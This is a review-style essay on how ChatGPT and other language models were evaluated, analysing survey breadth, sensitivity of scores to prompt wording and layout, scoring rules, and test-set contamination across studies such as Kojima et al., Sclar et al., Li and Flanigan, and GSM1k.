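Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. OpenAI had published no benchmark results for ChatGPT at the time. The evaluation covered 23 datasets and eight tasks, but it was done without API access and used only 30 to 200 items for each task.

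Their main finding was that ChatGPT beat the best earlier zero-shot results on 9 of 13 datasets. The nine include CNN/DailyMail, where it won by 0.02 ROUGE points (35.29 to 35.27). They also seem to include a dialogue dataset, counted by its BLEU score, on which ChatGPT lost by 11 points on ROUGE-L and by 8 on a measure of factual consistency. Its lead was large on some others, such as English sentiment (83.2 to 61.5).

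Bang and colleagues also wrote that ChatGPT beat fully fine-tuned models on four datasets, although their main table shows only three. On one of the three, EntailmentBank, it scored 93.3%, which matches 28 correct answers out of 30. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be from about 79% to 98%, a range that includes the fine-tuned model's 86.5%. The other two wins, on the plausibility of events and on scientific claims about COVID-19, are too large to dismiss as chance.

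Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT averaged 63.4% accuracy over ten categories of reasoning, and concluded that it was an unreliable reasoner. The average is hard to interpret because the categories differ in difficulty and in the score expected from guessing. The results for each category are more useful. ChatGPT did fairly well on questions about time but badly on space, mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

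The best argument for such a broad survey is that it can compare tasks within one language. Judged on sentiment alone, ChatGPT would have seemed to handle Javanese almost as well as English, since it classified 78% of Javanese sentences correctly and 84% of English ones. But it never identified the language as Javanese, and a native speaker accepted only 7 of its 30 translations from Javanese into English. For French, the figure was 29 of 30.

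Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, collected more than 49,000 responses on 25 tasks. ChatGPT did not match the best specialised model on any task, and it averaged 56.5%, against 73.7% for the specialised models.

They had chosen many subjective tasks, such as recognising emotions or deciding whether a text is offensive, because they expected ChatGPT to struggle with them. OpenAI had selected contractors who tended to agree with one another, whereas readers often disagree about what is offensive or funny. Without the emotion tasks, the average scores were 69.7% and 80%, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 10. ChatGPT's predictions also improved significantly when the prompt included three texts that the same reader had already labelled. Part of the gap on subjective tasks therefore comes from a lack of information about whose opinion the model should predict.

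Kocoń and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on five of the tasks. It lost much less than ChatGPT on tasks about the literal meaning of a text, such as answering questions.

The largest ChatGPT survey of 2023 covered 140 tasks and 255,000 responses. Much like the smaller surveys, it found that ChatGPT could attempt a very wide range of tasks and did impressively on several benchmarks, but was far from solving many of the harder tasks reliably. ChatGPT could also answer several questions put in a single prompt, an ability the researchers found mostly in instruction-tuned models.

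### A grid of tasks and measures

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, appeared just before ChatGPT and took a more systematic approach. Its developers first set out what an evaluation could include, then chose what to test. Each test is a scenario, defined by a task, a kind of text and a language. HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity. The developers measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. They also listed what was missing, so readers can see which abilities the results don't cover.

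HELM's standard prompts contained solved examples, so its scores are not zero-shot scores. Ye and colleagues' results on names show that a few examples can close a gap between two models, so a model's rank in HELM is a poor guide to how it will perform when given only an instruction. HELM's regular grid of models and scenarios is still well suited to statistical studies of how scores on different tasks are related.

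### What breadth costs

The surveys differ greatly in how much evidence stands behind each score:

| Survey | Models | Coverage | Items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo | 20 datasets | 56 to 3,453 per dataset |
| Ye and colleagues | Six, from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo | 21 datasets | 100, 1,000 or all, depending on the model |
| Bang and colleagues | ChatGPT of December 2022 | 23 datasets | 30 to 200 per task |
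| Kocoń and colleagues | ChatGPT, and GPT-4 on five tasks | 25 tasks | Over 49,000 responses in total |

Researchers who survey many tasks have little time for each, so they usually try few prompts. Ye and colleagues used three per dataset. Qin and colleagues reported results from the best prompt they had found, and said that trying a wider range would be an obvious improvement. Scores for the same task can therefore vary widely between studies. On CoNLL-2003, ChatGPT scored 44.8 in Ye and colleagues' survey, 53.2 in Qin and colleagues' and 67.2 in Li and colleagues' study of information extraction, though the model versions differed as well as the prompts. That range of 22 points is as large as the gain on MNLI from text-davinci-002 to gpt-3.5-turbo. All three scores are still far below the 93 to 95 of fine-tuned models, so the surveys are a better guide to large gaps than to a model's exact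 level.

Surveys also rely on old datasets because these are free, ready to use and come with published results to compare against. CoNLL-2003 was 20 years old when these groups tested ChatGPT on it. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024) warns that older test sets may be in ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI keeps secret.

Copying comparison scores from earlier papers saves the most work, but the models are then often compared on different test items. Bang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results on a few dozen items with other models' results on full test sets. Their ROUGE-1 score for ChatGPT on SAMSum was 35.29, while Qin and colleagues got 42.4 using all 819 chats and a later version of the model. ChatGPT is 12 points behind the fine-tuned model in Bang and colleagues' table, but would be only 5 points behind with Qin and colleagues' score. The lower score may also be a mistake,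 since Bang and colleagues' table gives exactly 35.29 for CNN/DailyMail too.

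## How prompts and scoring rules change the result

Two studies can give the same model the same test and get quite different scores. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 on the CoNLL-2003 named-entity test was 53.2 in Qin and colleagues' study but 44.8 in Ye and colleagues' survey. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 67.9% in Ye and colleagues' survey and 55.4% in Liu and colleagues' study of logical reasoning. Small details of the prompt, and of the rule for marking a reply right or wrong, can produce gaps this large or much larger.

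### One model, two scores

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Names, Qin and colleagues | Names, Ye and colleagues | MNLI, Ye and colleagues | MNLI, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 53.2 | 44.8 | 67.9 | 55.4 |
| Test items | 3,453 | 3,453 | 9,815 | 9,815 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | None | None | One |
| Choice of prompt | Best one found | Three best of a larger set | Three best of a larger set | One instruction |
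| Model version or date | 15–21 June 2023 | Around March 2023 | Around March 2023 | Version of 23 March 2023 |

Each comparison uses the same test items, so chance in sampling them cannot explain either gap. The remaining possible explanations are the prompt wording, the added example, the rule for extracting answers and the model version.

On names, the older model text-davinci-003 scored almost the same in both studies, 53.5 in one and 51.8 in the other. A stricter rule for matching names would probably have lowered its score too, so gpt-3.5-turbo's lower score more likely came from something that affected only that model. Ye and colleagues asked for all four types of name on one line, with a fixed slot for each, and gpt-3.5-turbo may have handled that layout badly. OpenAI may also have changed the model between March and June.

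The added example is unlikely to have lowered the MNLI score, since one example raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average from 69.0% to 71.7% in Ye and colleagues' tests. Something in Liu and colleagues' set-up probably lowered both models' scores, since GPT-4 scored only 64.1% there, less than the older model had scored in the other study. Liu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT is not optimised for questions with three labels, but the other study's score makes this doubtful.

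Nobody can settle either case by rerunning the tests, because OpenAI's end date for gpt-3.5-turbo has passed. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

### A closing phrase worth 40 points

Kojima and colleagues ran such an experiment on text-davinci-002. They tried two versions of the phrase that ends each prompt. One named the form of the answer, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was just "The answer is". They did this both with the plain prompt and after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

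| Test | Form of answer | Plain, form named | Plain, "The answer is" | Step by step, form named | Step by step, "the answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Coin Flip | Yes or no | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| Date Understanding | Letter | 49.3 | 33.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Letter | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| AddSub | Number | 72.2 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
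| GSM8K | Number | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 40.5 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require a chain of facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain text-davinci-002's score of 12.7%. Most of its replies probably contained no "yes" or "no", since it is hard to believe that it nearly always chose the wrong one.

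Kojima and colleagues did not report the share of unreadable replies, but one can estimate it. If the model's readable replies were right 54.3% of the time, as with the other phrase, then 23% of its replies (12.7 ÷ 54.3) were readable and 77% were not. The same calculation for Coin Flip gives 76%. Oddly, the phrase that caused the problem spelt out the two permitted answers.

The choice of phrase also changes how much step-by-step reasoning seems to help. Reasoning raised the StrategyQA score by 42 points when the phrase named the form of the answer, but lowered it by 2 points when the phrase was "The answer is". The gain therefore came from readable answers rather than better reasoning, and Kojima and colleagues rightly did not count StrategyQA among their successes. With "The answer is", the gain on Coin Flip shrinks from 79 points to 34, which is still large. The gain on GSM8K hardly changes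 (30 and 28 points), so the main arithmetic result holds with either phrase.

When the model had already reasoned step by step, changing the phrase that asks for its final answer never moved a score by more than 6 points. By then the model has usually written out its conclusion and only has to repeat it.

No prompt phrase was best on every task. On Date Understanding, a phrase that named the answer format raised the score by 16 points, perhaps because the model otherwise tended to write a date instead of the letter beside it. The scoring rule in the appendix by Kojima and colleagues takes the first capital letter from A to E as the answer, so a reply that begins with "Because" counts as B. The reply "B, C, and D", which text-davinci-002 gave to a CommonsenseQA question whose reference answer was B, also counts as B.

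Researchers can also leave out the prompts behind scores they copy from other papers. The plain zero-shot figures for text-davinci-002 in Qin and colleagues' tables match the higher of Kojima and colleagues' two scores on every test the papers share. The tables list 54.3% for StrategyQA and 49.3% for Date Understanding, although no single prompt phrase produced both scores.

### Sixteen ways to ask for reasoning

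The request to reason is sensitive to wording too. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences in that position on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems. These are some of the results:

| Sentence added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
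| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| None | 17.7 |

Adding irrelevant sentences did not improve accuracy, so extra words alone do not explain the gain. Accuracy with the nine sentences that encouraged reasoning ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%. The same model would have seemed much weaker if tested only with "The answer is after the proof". The lead of "Let's think step by step" over the single word "First" is within sampling error.

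### Removing the word "Answer"

Without instruction tuning, the original davinci depended heavily on the closing word "Answer". The table shows the percentage of its replies that Ye and colleagues could use, out of 100 per dataset:

| Dataset | With "Answer" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94 | 95 |
| MNLI (inference) | 100 | 71 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 100 | 33 |
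| Laptop reviews | 87 | 13 |
| SNLI (inference) | 86 | 0 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 100 | 0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 13 | 14 |

Without the cue, davinci would have scored zero on SNLI and MRPC, whatever it could have worked out about the sentences.

Both sets of reviews are used for the same task, judging the opinion of one feature of a product or restaurant, and the paper lists identically worded prompts for both. Yet with the cue, 87% of replies were usable for laptops and only 13% for restaurants. A prompt that works on one dataset may therefore fail on a very similar one. Davinci's zero-shot accuracy on the restaurant reviews was 10%. With three solved examples in the prompt, all its replies were usable and 99% were right, so the zero-shot score was almost useless as a measure of how well it could judge opinions.

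Stating the permitted answers in the prompt does not always help newer models either. Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both kept exactly to "entail" and "not entail" but strayed from "positive" and "negative" on film reviews.

### Three prompts, with and without examples

Ye and colleagues ran every model except davinci with three prompts per dataset. The table gives gpt-3.5-turbo's average score, followed by the variation between prompts, which seems to be a standard deviation:

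| Dataset | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a paragraph) | 55.3 ± 10.1 | 80.3 ± 2.4 | 80.7 ± 0.6 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | 43.4 ± 2.7 | 50.6 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 2.2 |
| MSRA (names in Chinese) | 20.2 ± 6.5 | 11.4 ± 5.7 | 52.5 ± 3.1 |
| WSJ (parts of speech) | Unusable | Unusable | 77.2 ± 2.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | 69.0 ± 2.9 | 71.7 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 1.5 |
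| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 87.3 ± 0.9 | 88.6 ± 0.6 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 66.1 ± 2.3 | 59.8 ± 1.1 | 58.5 ± 3.0 |

A standard deviation of 10.1 over three prompts means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. Most people would consider the three SQuAD prompts the same. One asked the model to refer to the passage and answer the question, another ended with "the correct answer to the given question is" before the final cue, and the third had no instruction, only the labels "Passage", "Question" and "Answer".

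The 2.7 figure for CoNLL-2003 probably understates how much wording matters, because the three prompts differ only in their opening words ("Please identify", "Please list all" and "Extract all") and specify the same layout. Qin and colleagues' 53.2 is more than three standard deviations above the three prompts' average, which is unsurprising if larger changes to a prompt can shift the score more.

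Examples helped most where the format of the answer was hard to guess, as with lists of names, short answers and tags for every word. They did little for MNLI and slightly lowered scores on film reviews and pronouns, where the model only has to choose between a few options. On film reviews, Ye and colleagues saw more irrelevant output as they added examples, and suspected that the prompts had become too long.

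Adding examples to the prompt can lower a model's score. code-davinci-002 rose from 69.0 to 72.8 on CoNLL-2003 with one example but dropped to 54.5 with three, although the tests used only 100 items. text-davinci-002 fell from 78.6 to 58.8 on SQuAD 1.1 with one example but reached 82.7 with three.

An experiment by Kojima and colleagues supports the idea that examples largely teach the form of the answer. They gave text-davinci-002 arithmetic problems with worked solutions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, in the prompt. On AQUA-RAT, which is also multiple-choice, these examples raised accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from arithmetic examples, which raised it to 39.0%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the CommonsenseQA examples raised accuracy only from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for arithmetic examples.

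The scoring rule can widen or narrow the gap between models. On SQuAD 1.1 with no examples, gpt-3.5-turbo trailed code-davinci-002 by 28 points on F1 and by 50 points (27.9 to 78.4) on exact match, which requires the reference answer and nothing else. gpt-3.5-turbo tends to answer in full sentences, which lose some credit under F1 and nearly all of it under exact match.

### Changing only the layout

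Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, went further and kept the words the same. They varied only things like the punctuation after a label, line breaks, capital letters, and whether options had letters or Roman numerals. For each task they calculated

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

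In a search of 320 prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, GPT-3.5's scores with the best and worst formats differed by a median of 6.4 points and a mean of 11.0. The gap was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks, and the largest was 56.2. Two formats that a researcher happened to pick would usually differ by less. However, the prompts contained solved examples, and zero-shot gaps could well be larger, judging by Ye and colleagues' results on SQuAD.

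Layout matters partly because it affects whether the model gives a valid answer. With the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon, Sclar and colleagues scored answers both by checking whether the reply began with the right answer and by finding which valid option had the highest probability. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 points when they compared probabilities, but between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they read the replies. For Falcon, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid replies was above 0.93, so its score mostly reflected whether it had given a valid answer.

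The two scoring methods can favour different layouts. On a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4% to 83% by the probability method. When Sclar and colleagues read the replies, apparently from the same model, the version with colons did better, by 61% to 33%.

Comparing models with a single fixed format can also favour one model over another. A format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, a different format reversed the order by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Significance tests account for chance variation in which questions are included, but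 not for variation due to the researchers' choice of prompt.

Changing only the layout of a prompt also affects open-ended writing. It changed LLaMA-2-7B's ROUGE-L score by at least 9.8 points on a quarter of 17 tasks such as writing the next sentence of a story. Summarisation researchers used to assume that readers would notice a 5-point gap.

### Are newer models still sensitive?

Recent papers treat prompt sensitivity as an unsolved problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls it well documented and cites a 2024 study of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The paper's most dramatic figure is a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for a mathematical cause. It treats the model as a function of its input and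 uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) provides a newer example from biology. Researchers gave models the same list of borderline genes and asked for a ranked top 20, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. The two selections were almost identical for some models but shared hardly any genes for others. Each prompt gave very stable results when repeated, so running one prompt many times doesn't show whether the results depend on its wording.

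*ReasonIF* (2025) provides opposing evidence from a test of how well reasoning models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. Each of three models did about equally well with two differently worded prompts, and the paper concludes that such models are largely insensitive to wording when the meaning stays the same. Two prompts are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the test did not measure task accuracy.

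Kimi K2 Thinking's score on Ku's law exam also hardly changed with the prompt, but the model got nearly everything right, so its score had little room to vary. GPT-4.1 was still sensitive to wording on the harder queue puzzles.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a finding that models become much less sensitive to the order of examples when the prompt contains hundreds of them. Adding many examples may therefore help in some cases, but this isn't an option for zero-shot use, where the prompt contains no examples.

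It is less clear whether newer models still benefit from being asked to reason. Reasoning models write a chain of thought anyway, so the request should matter less. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* and *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) discuss the effect of such a request, but they rely on Kojima and colleagues' results from 2022. Ku tested models with the reasoning phase switched off, which measures the value of the reasoning rather than the effect of asking for it.

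### What a fair report contains

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* argues that researchers should treat the prompt as an experimental factor, like the model or the dataset. This means running several prompts that differ in more than their opening verb, and publishing all of them.

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores instead of a single score. The range needs to be reported with the number of prompts tested, because testing more prompts finds more extreme scores. They expected that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the range by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. They accept that the score from one prompt is enough for someone building a product around that prompt.

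Researchers should pick their prompts using practice questions that are separate from the test questions. If Qin et al. and Ye et al. picked the prompts that scored best on the test questions, their reported scores are somewhat too high. To compare two models, it makes sense to run both with every prompt and report how often each one wins.

The share of unreadable answers belongs beside the accuracy, because

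accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers

On restaurant reviews, 13% of Davinci's answers were readable and 77% of those were right, giving a score of 10%. The 77% is more relevant if the format can be fixed, and the 10% if the model must be used as it is. Both figures are needed because a model might give readable answers mainly to the easy questions.

Finally, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" does not identify an exact model. Liu and colleagues gave the version, and Qin and colleagues gave the dates of their tests. A good report would give both, and would include the raw replies so that others could score them under a different rule even when the model is no longer available.

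## Whether the models had seen the tests

A test is not fair if the model learned the answers in training. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test material that appears in training data. Most of the datasets in the earlier sections had been public for years when OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not said which of them it included. In the clearest experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo did about as well on newly written arithmetic problems as on the old public ones, so memorised answers explain little of its score on the public problems. Other experiments suggest that its skills depended heavily on a task appearing in its familiar version.

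### Three kinds of exposure

Suppose a test asks whether film reviews are positive or negative. The training data could contain:

- the test reviews with their labels, so that the model can recall the answers and its score is a poor guide to how it handles new reviews
- other labelled reviews, so that the model has practised the task and its score should hold for new reviews, but not necessarily for tasks it has never practised
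- neither, so that the model has to rely on the instruction and on what it learned from ordinary text

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) use the title term to mean training on other examples of the task. They do not count test text that appears in the training data without its label, which is common because many test texts come from the web.

Li and Flanigan also define "zero-shot" strictly, to mean that the model has seen no examples of the task in the prompt or in training. By that definition, almost no test of an instruction-tuned model on summarisation is zero-shot, since OpenAI's ranking data for InstructGPT alone included about a thousand summarisation prompts. For a task this common, models differ in how much they were trained on it.

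Training on a dataset's labelled examples is not a problem for someone who only wants summaries, but it matters if researchers use the model's score as evidence that it can do a new task from an instruction alone. It also matters for comparisons with fine-tuned systems, because a model trained on those examples is partly a fine-tuned system itself.

### Datasets from before and after the training data

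Since outsiders cannot read OpenAI's training data, Li and Flanigan began with dates:

1. They took 12 models, five from the GPT-3 family and seven open ones, and noted when each model's training data ended. For gpt-3.5-turbo this was September 2021.
2. They tested the models on 16 classification datasets from 2009 to 2023, with and without examples in the prompt. This gave 192 pairs of a model and a dataset. The dataset was older than the end of the training data in 136 pairs and newer in 56.
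3. They compared each accuracy with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the dataset's most common label.

The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. The table gives some zero-shot accuracies in per cent. The last four datasets came out after the training data cutoff of every model shown.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Majority baseline | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
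|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (2009) | Whether one text follows from another | 52.7 | 29.6 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| SST-2 (2013) | Whether a film review is positive | 50.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 73.4 | 81.8 |
| QNLI (2018) | Whether a text answers a question | 50.5 | 28.0 | 57.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| BoolQ (2019) | Yes or no, from a passage | 62.2 | 19.6 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| NLI4Wills (2022) | Whether a statement in a will is valid | 55.7 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 41.6 |
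| CREPE (2023) | Whether a question assumes something false | 72.8 | 20.5 | 28.1 | 42.1 | 69.3 |
| FOMC (2023) | Whether a statement on monetary policy is "hawkish" or "dovish" | 49.4 | 33.3 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| NewsMet (2023) | Whether a headline is metaphorical | 52.3 | 20.4 | 57.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

On the nine datasets from 2009 to 2019, gpt-3.5-turbo beat the baseline by an average of 20 points, but on the four newest it fell short by an average of 2 points.

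The majority baseline is hard for a zero-shot model to beat, because the model is given no examples that show which label is common. On CREPE, a model that classified 70% of each kind of question correctly would have real skill but still score lower than a program that always gave the same answer. Some of the low scores also come from the form of the replies. On SST-2, davinci scored 0.3% with no examples and 91.7% with examples, while coin tosses would score about 50%.

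Li and Flanigan's margins of error are also too narrow. For scores near 50% on FOMC's 496 items, they give a margin of 2.6 points either way, but even a 95% interval would need 4.4. Some of the wins they count as significant may be noise, though an average lead of 20 points is too large to be.

### Were the newer datasets harder?

If the newer datasets were harder, scores on them would be lower even without contamination. To check this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks they knew to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K, and looked at fine-tuned models' accuracy on the rest. It had no relationship with a dataset's age (R² = 0.001, so the year accounted for 0.1% of the variation).

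This answers only part of the objection. Fine-tuning teaches a model what the labels mean, so accuracy after fine-tuning does not show how hard the task is for a model given only an instruction. The older datasets mostly contain ordinary questions about everyday English, while the newer ones cover subjects like legal wills and central banking, where the right label depends more on the annotators' definitions. Without those definitions a model can fail badly, as ChatGPT did on "miscellaneous" names.

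The pattern followed each model's own training cutoff, which is better evidence for contamination. gpt-3.5-turbo beat the baseline by 12 to 30 points on three datasets released in 2021, shortly before its training data ended. But it was also a better model than those with earlier cutoffs, so this result doesn't prove contamination.

Li and Flanigan also argue that instruction tuning cannot explain the GPT-3 family's progress, because scores rose on older datasets from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 but fell on newer ones. They call the fall statistically significant, but their tables don't support this. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets from 2021 onwards, and chance alone would produce at least five falls 23% of the time. With examples, accuracy rose on five of the seven. The comparison of older and newer datasets makes contamination plausible,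 but it doesn't show how much of the lead on older datasets is due to contamination.

### Looking for the examples themselves

Li and Flanigan could search the instruction data of only two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both versions of the open model LLaMA further trained on text from OpenAI's models. They found eight SST-2 examples in Alpaca's data, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points above LLaMA on SST-2. But it gained more on CREPE, 24.2 points, where they found no examples. A few examples may well help, but the size of the gains does not closely match the number of examples found.

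For OpenAI's models, Li and Flanigan instead asked the models to produce training examples for each task. gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 did so for all nine of the older datasets and four of the seven newer ones. text-davinci-001 did so for only three.

This is weak evidence because the examples did not have to match real ones. A model that can follow the request can invent a film review and label it positive without having seen the dataset. text-davinci-002 produced examples for FOMC even though the model came out in 2022 and the dataset in 2023. Li and Flanigan suggest that FOMC's creators had tried the task on GPT-3 models and that OpenAI then trained on their prompts. It seems at least as likely that the model had learned the words "hawkish" and "dovish" from financial news.

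This problem undermines their most striking result. For each model, they set aside the newer datasets for which it had produced examples. Of the 51 model-dataset pairs left, only one showed a significant win over the majority baseline. But 30 of those pairs involve open models with around 7 billion parameters, and another 14 involve davinci or text-davinci-001. Only two involve gpt-3.5-turbo, on NLI4Wills and CREPE. It beat the baseline by 10 points on FOMC, but that result was excluded because the model could write examples for the dataset. If writing examples is a sign of understanding a task, the rule removes the cases in which a model was likely to do well.

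Li and Flanigan's best evidence of a leak comes from Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. They asked for the queries without giving the names of the tables and columns. Later GPT-3 models reproduced more of the dataset's queries word for word, including the names. Models with more exact matches also scored higher when given the names, with a correlation of at least 0.88. Some matches could be lucky guesses, since many databases have a column called "name", and a model that is better at programming would guess right more often. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they could not determine how much the leak raised the scores.

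### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Another way to separate skill from recall is to change a rule so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base nine has no digit 9, so 14 + 25 is 40 instead of 39.

A model might fail just because it missed the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier check for each task, such as asking which number comes next in base nine. The table shows gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy in per cent, zero-shot and without a request to reason step by step:

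| Task | Changed rule | Score, usual rule | Score, changed rule | Easier check, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base eight | 100.0 | 8.3 | 96.5 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 100.0 | 6.6 | 77.0 |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 79.0 | 43.2 | 90.3 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | North and south swapped | 87.0 | 56.0 | 100.0 |
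| Working out what a Python program returns | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 39.8 | 9.7 | 21.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 60.1 | 54.4 | 90.0 |

Addition in base eight is the clearest case. The model nearly always gave the correct next number but got fewer than one sum in ten right. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise most of the base-ten sums from the web. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the base-eight score only to 12.6%.

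The result for logical conclusions comes from only 81 questions, but a drop of 36 points is far too large to be due to chance. The drop also agrees with Saparov and He's finding that text-davinci-002 reasoned better about real animals than about invented ones. The Python result is less informative, because the model also failed the easier check and may not have understood the new rule. In chess, half the openings were legal, so guessing would get about half right, and the model did not do much better even with the normal starting position.

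The changed tasks may also be harder in themselves. Most people would add more slowly in base nine, and Wu and colleagues concede that they could not always match the difficulty of the original tasks. They suspect that people would still get the answers right given enough time.

GPT-4's results support a milder conclusion than the title suggests. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 38.6% of the base-nine sums with no examples in the prompt and 88.4% with 16. In base eight, examples raised its score from 60.2% to 99.9%. Much of its difficulty was evidently unfamiliarity, which a few examples could remedy. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed one, so ordinary tests are still informative about more general skill.

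All of this can happen without a leak of test items. A model that adds perfectly in base ten will also add new base-ten numbers correctly, which is all most users need. But its score is poor evidence that it could apply the same procedure under unfamiliar rules.

### New problems to match old ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI checked more directly for memorised answers. They paid people to write a new test, GSM1k, as similar as possible to GSM8K.

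The writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and had to write a new problem with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Zhang and colleagues kept the 1,205 that best matched GSM8K in the size of their answers, since large numbers are harder for models.

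The new problems seem to match the old ones well. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test is if anything slightly easier.

These are some of the models' accuracies in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 |
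| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |

gpt-3.5-turbo lost about 1 point, well within chance, and with a different prompt it did 1.7 points better on the new problems. A true drop of up to about 4 points would still fit the main result, but memorised answers cannot explain much of a score of 76%. These were few-shot tests, with five solved examples in each prompt. Zhang and colleagues also ran them in 2024, so the result may not hold for the versions that researchers tested in early 2023. And if OpenAI had trained the model on thousands of other school problems, its scores on both tests would have risen together.

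Several smaller models from other companies did lose ground, by up to 8 points. To find out whether they had memorised the test, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K:

average log-probability per character = (1/*c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the tokens before *x*ᵢ)

Here *c* is the number of characters and *x*ᵢ is the *i*th token. Text that a model saw in training usually gets a higher value. Models with higher values tended to lose more on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

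Math-Shepherd, one of the exceptions, lost 7 points although it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. A score can be too high without a leak, for instance if developers train on very similar problems or release whichever version did best on the test. A small leak can also leave the score unchanged. The Llemma models, also exceptions, lost hardly anything although their developers reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

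### Test data that researchers sent to OpenAI

Researchers who tested ChatGPT may have contaminated later models. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations. By contrast, OpenAI promised from March 2023 not to train on data sent through its API.

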